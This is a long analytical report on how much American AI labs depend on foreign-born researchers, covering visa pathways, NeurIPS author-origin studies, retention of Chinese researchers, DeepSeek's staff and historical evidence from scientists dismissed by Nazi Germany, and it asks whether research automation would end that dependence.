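# Foreign-born researchers in American AI labs, and whether automation would end the need for them

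## What it means for a country to depend on foreign researchers

In June 2025, Meta named 11 researchers joining its new Superintelligence Lab, which aims to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's New York Times article *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), draw a large part of their US-based research staff from abroad, above all from China and India. Some people expect this reliance to restrain the United States, because a country that needs foreign talent has to stay attractive to it. AI systems that do AI research might end the need for foreign researchers.

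Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the hires in a memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full. They include a co-creator of ChatGPT and a technical lead for Google's Gemini models. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. All 11 came from Meta's competitors, so as far as the list shows, the United States gained no researchers.

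An immigrant researcher may have trained abroad, in the United States, or both. Metz and Tan describe the 11 as educated in other countries, but Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, write that almost all of them hold doctorates from American universities. Both can be true if Metz and Tan are referring to undergraduate degrees, which is how Bizz Buzz's *Meta's Superintelligence Dream Team* (2025) put it. Ji Lin, one of the 11, earned his first degree in China and his doctorate at MIT before working at Nvidia and OpenAI, so he could be counted as a product of Chinese or American education, depending on the degree.

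### Four groups that share one name

"Foreign talent" can mean any of four groups. The foreign-born are people born outside the country where they work, whatever their current citizenship. The foreign-educated earned a degree abroad, though most counts are based only on the first degree. Foreign nationals are not citizens of the country where they work, though some laws exclude permanent residents from this group. People on temporary visas are foreign nationals whose permission to stay has an end date.

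Writers move easily from one of these groups to another. In a few consecutive sentences, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives figures for immigrants among the founders of AI startups, non-citizens among people earning AI doctorates, and the foreign-born among Silicon Valley's technology workers. Each figure may be right, but readers can't compare them directly. A founder who moved from India and became a citizen in 1995 counts as an immigrant and as foreign-born, but not as a non-citizen.

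Studies that count foreign-born researchers often lack data on where people were born. Fry and Glennon followed 1,757 graduates of top American doctoral programmes who had written dissertations on AI. Without birthplaces or visa records, they classified anyone with a foreign undergraduate degree as an immigrant. They then checked this rule with a survey, which 14 percent of those contacted completed. Among these respondents, the rule had correctly labelled 81 percent of immigrants and 98 percent of natives. It therefore undercounts the foreign-born, mostly because it misses people who came as children or for college.

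### From student visa to citizenship

An American scientist can go from university to a job at a lab without government approval, but *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) points out that a foreign scientist needs it at every stage. The usual path has five steps and moves a person from one group to another. Meera, an invented researcher who illustrates this path, was born in Pune and took her first degree in India.

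At 22 she comes to the United States for a doctorate on an F-1 visa, the ordinary visa for full-time students. The law sets no yearly limit on F-1 visas, which is much of the reason to come this way. A lab that wanted to hire her straight from India would usually have to get her a work visa, and the government limits how many of those it issues. This is why Fry and Glennon call the American doctorate a "legal ladder" into the AI industry.

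At 28 Meera graduates and joins a lab under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets her work in her field while still on her student visa. Any graduate can have 12 months of OPT, and graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can have 24 more. OPT has no cap either. *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that 418,781 people had OPT permission at some point in 2024. Indians and Chinese made up 59 percent of participants between 2020 and 2024. OPT is mainly useful to someone like Meera because three years of work give her employer several chances at the next step.

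That step is the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Her employer has to petition for it, and companies compete for 85,000 new places a year, with 20,000 reserved for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt from the cap. Employers entered 343,981 eligible registrations in the lottery for fiscal year 2026, and the government selected 120,141, according to Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026). That draw was random, but a rule that took effect in February 2026 favours higher-paid workers, which should help anyone on a frontier lab's salary. Meera loses the lottery at 29 and gets her visa at 30. It lasts three years, and her employer can renew it for three more, or for longer while a green card application is pending, according to the Congressional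 Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025).

With a stronger record, she could have avoided the lottery by applying for an O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". In the sciences, the regulations require an applicant to be "one of a small percentage who has risen to the very top" of the field, according to LSU's *O-1 Visa Status*. The visa has no annual cap and no restriction by nationality, according to *O-1 Visa*, a guide by the law firm Locke Immigration.

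The fourth step is the green card, which makes her a permanent resident and is the first step where her birthplace matters. The law allows a base of 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, about half of which go to spouses and children, and no single country may receive more than 7 percent. Demand from India and China far exceeds that share, so people born there wait in separate queues, even if they have since become citizens of another country. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) lists the State Department's cutoffs for November 2026. In the second preference category, which covers people with advanced degrees, the government had reached people born in India who joined the queue before November 2013. The cutoff was October 2021 for people born in China and April 2025 for those born in most other countries. The first category, which covers outstanding researchers, moves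 faster, with cutoffs of February 2023 for India and August 2023 for China, and no queue for most other countries. Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reported that none of the three main Indian dates moved in December.

Meera's employer sponsors her in the first category when she is 31, and she gets her green card at 35. In the second category, she would have been 44 if she had waited as long as the Indians now at the front of that queue. The green card lets her change jobs freely and apply for citizenship after five years. She becomes a citizen at 40, 18 years after she arrived. Tufts University's *High skilled immigrants pathway to citizenship* (2025) puts the whole process at 10 to 20 years or more for many people.

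| Meera's position | Foreign-born | Foreign-educated (first degree) | Foreign national | On a temporary visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, from 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At a lab on OPT, then H-1B, from 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green card holder, from 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some laws exempt her | No |
| Citizen, from 40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Citizen, had her parents brought her over at six | Yes | No | No | No |

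Her work at the lab may stay the same from the second row to the fourth. A count of visa holders stops including her at 35, while a count by country of first degree includes her until she retires. A rule against foreign nationals could apply to her until she is 40, but a cut in student visas can't affect her once she has graduated.

According to Brookings, only about 40 percent of first-time H-1B approvals go to people who were previously on student visas or their dependants. But roughly three-quarters of employment-based green cards go to people already in the United States on a temporary visa, so most of these immigrants decide to settle after years of living there.

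### How much a country would lose, and for how long

A country depends on foreign researchers to the extent that, if they left or stopped coming, it would lose research it could not soon replace. Measuring this dependence requires estimating how much research would be lost and how long it would take to replace.

A country's dependence on foreign researchers is the difference between what it can do with them and what it could do with only its own people. A head count doesn't measure this. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers are foreign-born. If all 60 leave and 50 equally good Americans are waiting for a post, the lasting gap is only ten. Now suppose that only five people at the lab know how to rescue a very large training run when it starts to fail, and three of them leave. The lab loses only 3 percent of its staff, but its work is set back by perhaps a year. The Institute for Progress,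 a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, also compares the workforce with what domestic supply alone could provide, and concludes that foreign talent makes the American AI workforce much stronger. Among technical AI occupations, it finds the best evidence of a lasting shortage for computer research scientists, probably the category closest to the work of a frontier lab.

According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. If anything like that is true, some individual researchers are very hard to replace. Such pay is much weaker evidence that the country depends on them, because Meta is paying partly for an advantage over OpenAI, and American research is about as strong after a researcher moves from one company to the other.

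A country can fill a gap left by foreign researchers by training its own students, drawing people from neighbouring fields, recruiting from other countries, or automating the work. Training students is slow, since a doctorate commonly takes five years or more, and a new graduate can't replace someone who has led the training of several large models. Research automation, meaning AI systems that do the work of researchers and research engineers, could in principle fill the gap much faster, and could do so for every lab at once.

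### Who still has to be won over

The stock is the foreign-born researchers already in the country, and the inflow is those who arrive each year. Goodwill is the willingness of foreign researchers to come and stay, and of their home governments to let them. A country needs it only from people who have yet to come or could still leave. For example, the United States has to persuade Meera at 21, when she also has offers from Toronto and Zurich. At 45, she is a citizen with children at school and could still leave, but it would take much more to move her.

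The difference between researchers already in the country and new arrivals matters because the existing group shrinks slowly. If 4 percent of 1,000 foreign-born researchers left or retired each year and nobody new arrived, 815 would remain after five years and 665 after ten. If hostility in the country raised the yearly loss to 20 percent, only 328 would remain after five years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government expecting automation within five years could put off new arrivals with much less harm than it would do by offending the researchers it already has. A government expecting to wait 20 years would need both groups.

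Changes in the inflow of foreign students also take years to affect the labs. Brookings projected a 29 percent fall in new student visas for 2025. Most of any effect on the supply of new doctorates will come around 2030 or later, when those students would have graduated.

A foreign researcher can also lose goodwill towards a company while keeping it towards the country. According to Metz and Tan, Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in 2025 that he had left Anthropic partly because its executives publicly called China a serious security threat. He went to Google and stayed in the United States.

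### The argument, link by link

The argument about restraint has five steps, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The United States leads in AI partly because foreign researchers work in its labs. To keep them, it must stay on good terms with them and with the governments that could stop them from coming. That takes restraint: predictable visas, decent treatment of foreigners, and perhaps gentler conduct towards China and India than Washington would choose if it didn't need their researchers. AI systems that can do the researchers' work would end that need. The United States would then stop showing restraint.

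1. *The United States depends on foreign researchers.* It would lose a great deal of research without them and could not soon replace it. A high share of foreign-born staff makes this likely without settling it, for the reasons above.

2. *Dependence makes goodwill necessary.* This fails if researchers would come regardless of what they think of the government. They might: Fry and Glennon list high American wages and the scarcity of advanced research posts at home among the forces that bring them.

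3. *Goodwill requires restraint.* A government might buy goodwill instead, with money or quick green cards, or it might spare the few thousand people it wants and treat everyone else harshly. An uncapped visa for extraordinary ability already makes that partly possible. This link also comes in a modest version, about how a country treats immigrants, and an ambitious one, about how it treats other countries. Evidence for the modest version is not evidence for the ambitious one.

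4. *Research automation removes the dependence.* For this AI has to replace researchers, and making them more productive is a different thing. A system that doubles what Meera gets done in a week makes losing her more expensive, at least for as long as the work still needs her.

5. *Once the dependence goes, so does the restraint.* That follows only if nothing else was holding the country back. Courts, voters, trade and the fear of retaliation might all go on doing so after the last foreign researcher had become unnecessary.

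## Where researchers in American AI labs come from, and whether they stay

About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers working in the United States earned their first degree abroad, and China supplied more of them than any other foreign country. Most of the Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 are still there, but a growing share of new Chinese researchers never come. These findings describe people who publish at academic conferences. There is no good public count of who works at the frontier labs.

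### Authors at one conference

Most of the numbers come from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, the largest yearly meeting in AI research. Its reviewers accept about a quarter of the papers they receive, so its authors are a reasonable stand-in for the field's leading researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, studied the authors of 2019 and 2022 before it closed in 2025. Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the results in September 2026 as the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

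The 2025 conference had 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang took the career histories from OpenReview, the website where authors submit their papers and enter their own education and jobs (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). They processed the histories with AI tools, and people checked the results. This gave them 10,280 researchers with a full record from first degree to current employer. The exact number comes from *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article Ma wrote for the Washington Post. Like MacroPolo, Ma and Yang counted researchers as coming from the country of their first degree.

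By that measure, 57 percent of the researchers were of Chinese origin and 13 percent were of US origin. China employed 41 percent of them and the United States 34 percent. Three years earlier, the United States employed 46 percent and China 27 percent. Much of the change comes from Chinese researchers working in China. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69 percent now work there, up from 57 percent in 2022.

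In 2019, American institutions employed nearly 60 percent of top researchers, about six times China's share, according to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). By 2022, the share of top researchers with a Chinese first degree had risen from 29 to 47 percent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). About 18 percent had an American first degree, according to The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* The table's second set of workplace figures for 2022 comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

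| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | about 18% | 13% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% or 42% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

For 2022, the Carnegie Endowment puts 46 percent of researchers in the United States and 27 percent in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 and 28 percent for the same conference. The figures probably differ because the two counts assign people to countries differently. In its 2019 edition, MacroPolo used the location of the employer's headquarters for some figures and the location of the researcher for others. The choice affects researchers such as Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took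 his doctorate in Hong Kong. He helped write one of the most cited papers of the century while working at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Counting by headquarters would have placed him in the United States at the time, even though he worked in China.

Counting by headquarters should raise the American share and lower the Chinese one, because American companies run many labs abroad. The two sets of 2022 figures do differ in this way. Leaving out graduate students could have the same effect, because they make up a larger share of researchers in China. Students are 47 percent of active AI researchers there and about 30 percent in the West, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science that The Economist published in 2026. Both explanations for the difference are guesses. Comparing 46 percent with 34 is the safest way to measure the change since 2022, because both figures come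 from the same study.

The Economist independently examined a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 51 percent had begun their careers in China and 12 percent in the United States. Chinese organisations employed 37 percent and American ones 32 percent. The Chinese figures are a few points lower than Carnegie China's, perhaps because Carnegie China included only people who had filled in a complete career history. But China leads in both studies, and the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China is almost the same (68 and 69 percent).

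The American share can fall while the number of researchers in the United States grows. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the United States had roughly 60 percent more authors in 2025. The number of authors in China grew much faster.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures include moves from any year, not just 2025. The American figure matches the number of researchers in the sample who work in the United States minus the number who took their first degree there. It measures the country's net gain of researchers from abroad over time, so it would stay high for years after new arrivals stopped.

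The study's best-known figure is that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who return home, because they count as Chinese-origin researchers working in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the one US-origin researcher as having made the reverse move, which could be misread to mean that hardly any Chinese researchers go home. The ratio also rests on very few US-origin researchers in China, at most about 60, because only about 1,830 of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample work outside China. Some of them may be Chinese people who went to college in America and then went home.

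### Who works in the United States

The mix of origins among researchers already working in the United States is the most useful figure for the argument about dependence. Sheehan and Zhuang found that in 2019, 31 percent of researchers at American institutions had an American first degree and 27 percent a Chinese one, while Europe and India each accounted for 11 percent. *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* (Ngo, 2025) reports that by 2022 the Chinese share had overtaken the American share, reaching nearly 40 percent. MacroPolo put the combined share of the two groups at 75 percent.

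The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States rose another four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, which would take it a little above 40 percent. Its other figures allow an estimate of the American share. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2 percent of the sample work in the United States, which is about 3,520 people. Subtracting the net gain of 2,145 leaves about 1,370 researchers with an American first degree. According to the study, 89 percent of these researchers work in the United States, which is about 1,220 people, or 35 percent of everyone working there.

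The Economist also found that about 35 percent of authors at American institutions had an American first degree. The two studies therefore agree that around 65 percent came from abroad, close to the two-thirds that MacroPolo found in 2019. But The Economist puts the Chinese share at 35 percent, which would mean it has fallen since 2022, while Carnegie China found a rise. Part of the difference may be chance. Only about 400 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample worked at American institutions, so a share of 27 percent could easily be four points too high or too low. The 2022 sample was also much smaller than the one for 2025. Chinese-origin researchers probably make up between 35 and a little over 40 percent of the total, and it isn't clear whether their share is still rising.

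Chinese-origin researchers make up a growing share of the American workforce, even though a smaller fraction of them now work in the United States. In 2019, 56 percent of them were there, and the 2025 figures imply that only between a fifth and a quarter are there now. Their share of the American workforce could still rise because China now produces so many more researchers.

India matters less at this level than its place in immigration debates might suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India's share of top researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and the share of Indian researchers working in the United States also fell. MacroPolo found that one in five Indian researchers already worked in India in 2022, whereas nearly all had gone abroad in 2019.

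China depends on foreign researchers far less than the United States does. The Carnegie figures imply that of roughly 4,170 researchers working in China, only about 100 took their first degree elsewhere. Foreign researchers make up 2 or 3 percent of top researchers in China, compared with about 65 percent in the United States. Over the past two years the Chinese government has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Any large effect of these efforts is not yet visible among conference authors.

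In 2020, MacroPolo considered a similar case, in which the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every researcher from China and all of them went home. The United States would have lost 29 percent of its top researchers, and its lead over China would have shrunk by two-thirds. By 2025 that lead was gone, and the same exercise would leave China with two to three times as many top researchers as the United States. The exercise assumes that nobody replaces those who leave, so it estimates the initial gap but not how long it would last.

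All these studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for birthplace, which is more accurate for some countries than for others. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a report on the AI workforce by the European think tank Interface, notes that international students make up only about 4 percent of undergraduates in the United States and less than half a percent in India, so few first degrees from either country are misleading about birthplace. But those few matter more among leading researchers. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures behind many advances in computer vision, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so a count by first degree classes her as US-origin. Fry and Glennon's survey found the same kind of undercount, so the true share of foreign-born researchers is probably somewhat higher than 65 percent.

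### Six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang instead followed the same people over time. Sheehan had worked on MacroPolo's first study, whose sample of 675 authors from 2019 included exactly 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. In late 2025, he and Zhuang looked up where those 100 people were working. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

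This works out to a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, the United States would still have almost 80 percent of the group after ten years. The estimate is based on only 100 people, so the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. But it fits with older evidence that about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed for the long term.

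The people in this group had reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, searches of electronic devices at the border, and prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of Chinese researchers at American universities, 42 percent said they felt the government had racially profiled them. The survey covered many fields and different people, so it can't show how the 100 felt, but it does show that the government had lost a good deal of goodwill among Chinese scientists in the years when 87 of the 100 stayed.

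This fits poorly with the argument that dependence leads to restraint, since the United States kept most of these researchers without treating Chinese scientists especially well. They may have stayed partly because leaving becomes harder with time. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors and 41 work for companies, more than half of them at the largest technology firms. The other six are finishing doctorates or are in temporary research posts. The study can't show how much worse their treatment would have to get before they left.

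The ten who went to China also had an influence out of proportion to their number. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large AI-focused technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before starting Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its Kimi models, whose weights anyone can download. If Yang had stayed, the retention rate would have been 88 percent instead of 87, but the United States might have had another leading AI company and China one fewer.

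Younger researchers may be less likely to stay. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors who had earned a graduate degree abroad, The Economist found that 12 percent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 percent had by 2025. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that about 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30 percent went back. Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS to recruit such researchers.

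These figures and the 87 in 100 can both be right. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already working or studying in the United States in 2019, while The Economist looked at a new set of authors each time, including recent graduates and people who had studied in other countries. People who have just finished a doctorate can leave a country more easily because they have fewer ties there.

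The 28 percent may also be too high. A Chinese graduate who becomes a professor in Beijing will probably keep publishing at NeurIPS, while one who joins OpenAI may never publish there again and so drop out of the sample. As American labs hire more graduates, the share who appear to be going home will therefore rise.

Returnees gave The Economist several reasons for going back, including a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some still thought the United States was a better place to do research, and some complained about long hours at Chinese companies. A Chinese government programme, the Qiming Plan, offers returning scientists salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers in the United States avoid foreign travel because they fear border officials won't let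 them back in.

The visa restrictions and research cuts of 2025 and 2026 have so far had little chance to affect the figures in these studies because, as experts told IANS, most people who published in 2025 had decided where to study several years earlier.

### The staff of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, is the one leading AI company whose staff researchers have studied in detail. It surprised investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on reasoning. DeepSeek lists the contributors to its papers by name. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to look up the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers.

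Zegart and Johnston found past or present affiliations for 201 people. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American institution at some point. Of those 49, 31 had stayed for a single year and nine for five years or more. Only three of the nine were still affiliated with an American institution. They conclude that American universities are training researchers who then strengthen China's AI industry.

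In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added two papers and brought the total to 356 authors. The findings were similar. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent had ended up in China. Eighty had been at an American institution at some point, and on average they were the most cited in the group.

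These figures don't measure how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because everyone in the study had worked on a DeepSeek paper, and people who work for a company in Hangzhou will mostly live in China. For the same reason, a study of Chinese-born staff at OpenAI would find that nearly all had stayed in America. To measure retention, a study has to start with people in the United States and track where they go, as Sheehan and Zhuang's did.

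The career histories may also contain errors. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital, a drug company and an American medical school among the current employers of supposed DeepSeek authors. Many Chinese researchers have identical names when written in English, so a catalogue can easily merge two people's records, although it is possible that an AI researcher moved to a children's hospital. Merged records would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1 held a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston counted visits and jobs as well as degrees, so the two findings could both be true.

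DeepSeek's team, trained mostly in China, built a model close to the best in the world. This suggests that a country can reach the frontier of AI without many foreign researchers if it produces enough of its own. China produced 57 percent of the top researchers in the 2025 sample, and the United States produced 13 percent. An American lab that hired only from that 13 percent would have less than a quarter as many candidates as a Chinese lab hiring only at home.

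### The wider AI workforce

Conference authors are a small elite, and other studies cover many more people. 凤凰网 reports Digital Science figures of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Interface covers 1.6 million people worldwide whose online professional profiles suggest that they work in AI. Many are ordinary software developers or data scientists, and some only have an interest in AI.

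In this larger group, more people trained in India than in China. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of AI workers in the United States who had trained in India rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent, while the share who had trained in China fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent. An American policy that drove away Indian workers would therefore affect companies that build products with AI more than it would affect research published at NeurIPS, while rules aimed at Chinese researchers would affect the NeurIPS research more.

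Interface suggests that the fall in Chinese-trained workers shows China succeeding in bringing its people home, but it looks more like a change in the data, for instance in how many Chinese workers keep public profiles. Over 17 months, the Chinese-trained share fell by 27 percent of its earlier level in the United States, 29 percent in Singapore and 27 percent in France, even though these countries have very different immigration policies and relations with China. A strong pull from China could have affected all three at once, but it seems a less likely explanation for such similar falls. Interface also used an AI model to classify who counted as an AI worker, and the model was right about 80 percent of the time in a test on 100 profiles.

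The consulting firm BCG (2026), which tracks 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree, found that the number of AI specialists who moved to another country fell by 12 percent in 2025. The number fell by almost as much for all highly skilled workers (11.6 percent), so the decline probably had little to do with AI. Among people with doctorates, the number fell by 19 percent.

The United States' share of the world's mobile workers rose in three of BCG's four categories but fell in the fourth, AI. The number of AI specialists moving between countries fell by 12 percent, so the number moving to the United States must have fallen by more. One year's figures could be a blip, but they fit the conference data, in which researchers already in the country mostly stay while the inflow weakens relative to other countries'.

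### Inside the labs

The main problem with conference samples is that the frontier labs now publish very little. A researcher who spends three years improving OpenAI's models may have no public papers from that time. The Economist points out that this makes American research look weaker than it is, because so many of the country's best researchers work at secretive companies. Chinese researchers also have more reason to publish at NeurIPS, since universities often expect it for promotion and Chinese AI companies are more open about their work.

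So the true American share of leading researchers is probably higher than 34 percent. The effect of secrecy on the mix of origins within the United States is less clear. If universities had a much higher proportion of foreign researchers than companies do, samples made up mostly of academics would exaggerate how much the labs depend on foreign researchers. MacroPolo's figures for 2019, when the companies published more, are somewhat reassuring, because more than 60 percent of the students in that sample were international, close to the two-thirds for everyone at American institutions. But frontier labs have grown enormously since then and may hire differently.

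The lists of contributors that labs sometimes publish with their models seem a better source. The Economist examined the 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5, its leading model of 2025, and found that 15 percent, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list also includes staff in marketing, design and leadership, who are probably less likely to have studied in China. If a third of the people listed were not researchers, and none of that third had a Chinese degree, the share among researchers would be about 22 percent. The count also leaves out people born in China who took all their degrees elsewhere.

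A leaked list of the first staff of Meta's Superintelligence Lab, longer than the 11 names in Zuckerberg's memo, described half of them as being from China. Meta recruited this small group at great expense, so we can infer little from it about the company's other AI researchers, let alone those at other labs. The two lists put the Chinese share anywhere from 15 to 50 percent, depending on the company, on whether the list includes people who aren't researchers, and on what "from China" means. Neither list gives a total for all foreign-born staff.

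Zegart and Johnston took the names of 265 authors from a report on o1, an earlier OpenAI model, but only to compare how often other researchers had cited them. Looking up where those people studied would give a better count of where a large part of one lab's technical staff came from, though it would not show their birthplaces or citizenship.

Visa records are official and exact, but they don't measure how many foreign-born researchers a lab employs. Anthropic received approval for 219 H-1B workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to government data cited in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). H-1B workers can also be engineers, analysts or accountants, and some of the 219 may have left. A worker whose visa the company renewed could be counted more than once. The figure also leaves out recent graduates on OPT, people with O-1 visas, green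 card holders, naturalised citizens and everyone at the company's offices abroad.

Comparing companies by their visa counts is even less useful. Meta, Google and Microsoft employ tens of thousands of engineers who work on advertising, cloud computing and other products, so they file far more petitions than Anthropic or OpenAI. A company with thousands of H-1B workers could have fewer foreign AI researchers than one with a few hundred. Even a single company's count can fall because foreign staff are leaving or because they are getting green cards, in which case they are more likely to stay.

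When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that limits on immigration could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled employees, and that the government might take immigration action against its staff because of the company's positions on AI policy. Companies that go public have to list serious risks, and their lawyers tend to include anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. The warning is evidence that Anthropic thinks it could lose people it needs, but it doesn't show how many.

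## What happens to research when foreign scientists are let in or kept out

About 65 percent of the leading AI researchers working in the United States came from abroad. How much American research would shrink without them depends on what everyone else would have done instead, so the loss would not necessarily be 65 percent.

If the United States had refused a visa to Meera, the invented researcher from Pune, when she was 22, someone else would have taken her place in the doctoral programme, perhaps an American who was nearly as good. Meera might have done the same research in Toronto. Americans could still have used it if she published it, but not if a company there kept it secret. The people she would have worked with in the United States might have done worse without her, or better if she would have competed with them for jobs and computing power.

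Suppose a foreign scientist who is kept out would have written ten good papers in the United States, and her replacement writes seven. If her would-be colleagues also write four fewer papers without her help, the country loses seven papers in all. If they instead write three more because they don't have to compete with her, it loses none.

Nobody can observe the same country with and without its immigrants, so economists look for natural experiments, which are events that add or remove researchers for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. This makes it fair to compare the people affected with similar people who weren't. Several of the best examples come from the 1920s and 1930s.

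### The scientists Germany dismissed

In April 1933, Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that forced Jewish civil servants, including professors, out of their posts. It dismissed more than 1,200 Jewish academics. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. He found no sign that losing colleagues in the same department made them less productive, even when those colleagues had been outstanding. But scientists who lost a co-author of average quality published about 13 percent less in physics and 16.5 percent less in chemistry.

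The dismissals did lasting harm to the departments themselves. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared them with the Allied bombing of universities. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientific talent lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only a quarter as much, and the department recovered. According to Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, the damage from the dismissals lasted because the departments filled their empty posts with weaker scientists.

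These comparisons are between German departments, so they miss any harm the regime did to all of them at once. The result about buildings may also be out of date. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) reports that scientists who lose specialised equipment to fires, floods or explosions suffer a large and persistent fall in output. A frontier lab would surely suffer the same if it lost its computers.

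### What 26 chemists did for American patents

The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. Twenty-six of them ended up working in the United States, and another 26 in Britain. Moser and colleagues used patents to see what difference the émigrés in the United States made. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. The émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb are much harder to study this way, because their work was often secret.

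German and Austrian academic chemists held American patents in 166 classes of technology, and those who emigrated had patented in 60 of them. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in those 60 classes compared with the other 106.

Because the émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues predicted where they would work from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with an American career in mind. The estimated increase rose to 71 percent. That would make sense if the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields than other chemists, and some evidence suggests they did. Antisemitism kept them out of many good positions. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked "too Jewish".

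Most of the growth came from Americans who were new to these fields. Inventors already working there didn't become more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, so the émigrés seem to have enlarged American chemistry without displacing anyone.

This is a very large effect for 26 people, only 13 of whom took out any American patents. The estimate falls noticeably once Moser and colleagues allow for trends already under way in each class before 1933. They point out that younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields as the 26 professors, so the increase probably reflects the work of a bigger group. Even so, a small number of very good scientists probably had an effect far beyond their own work.

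### Scientists the quotas were not meant to stop

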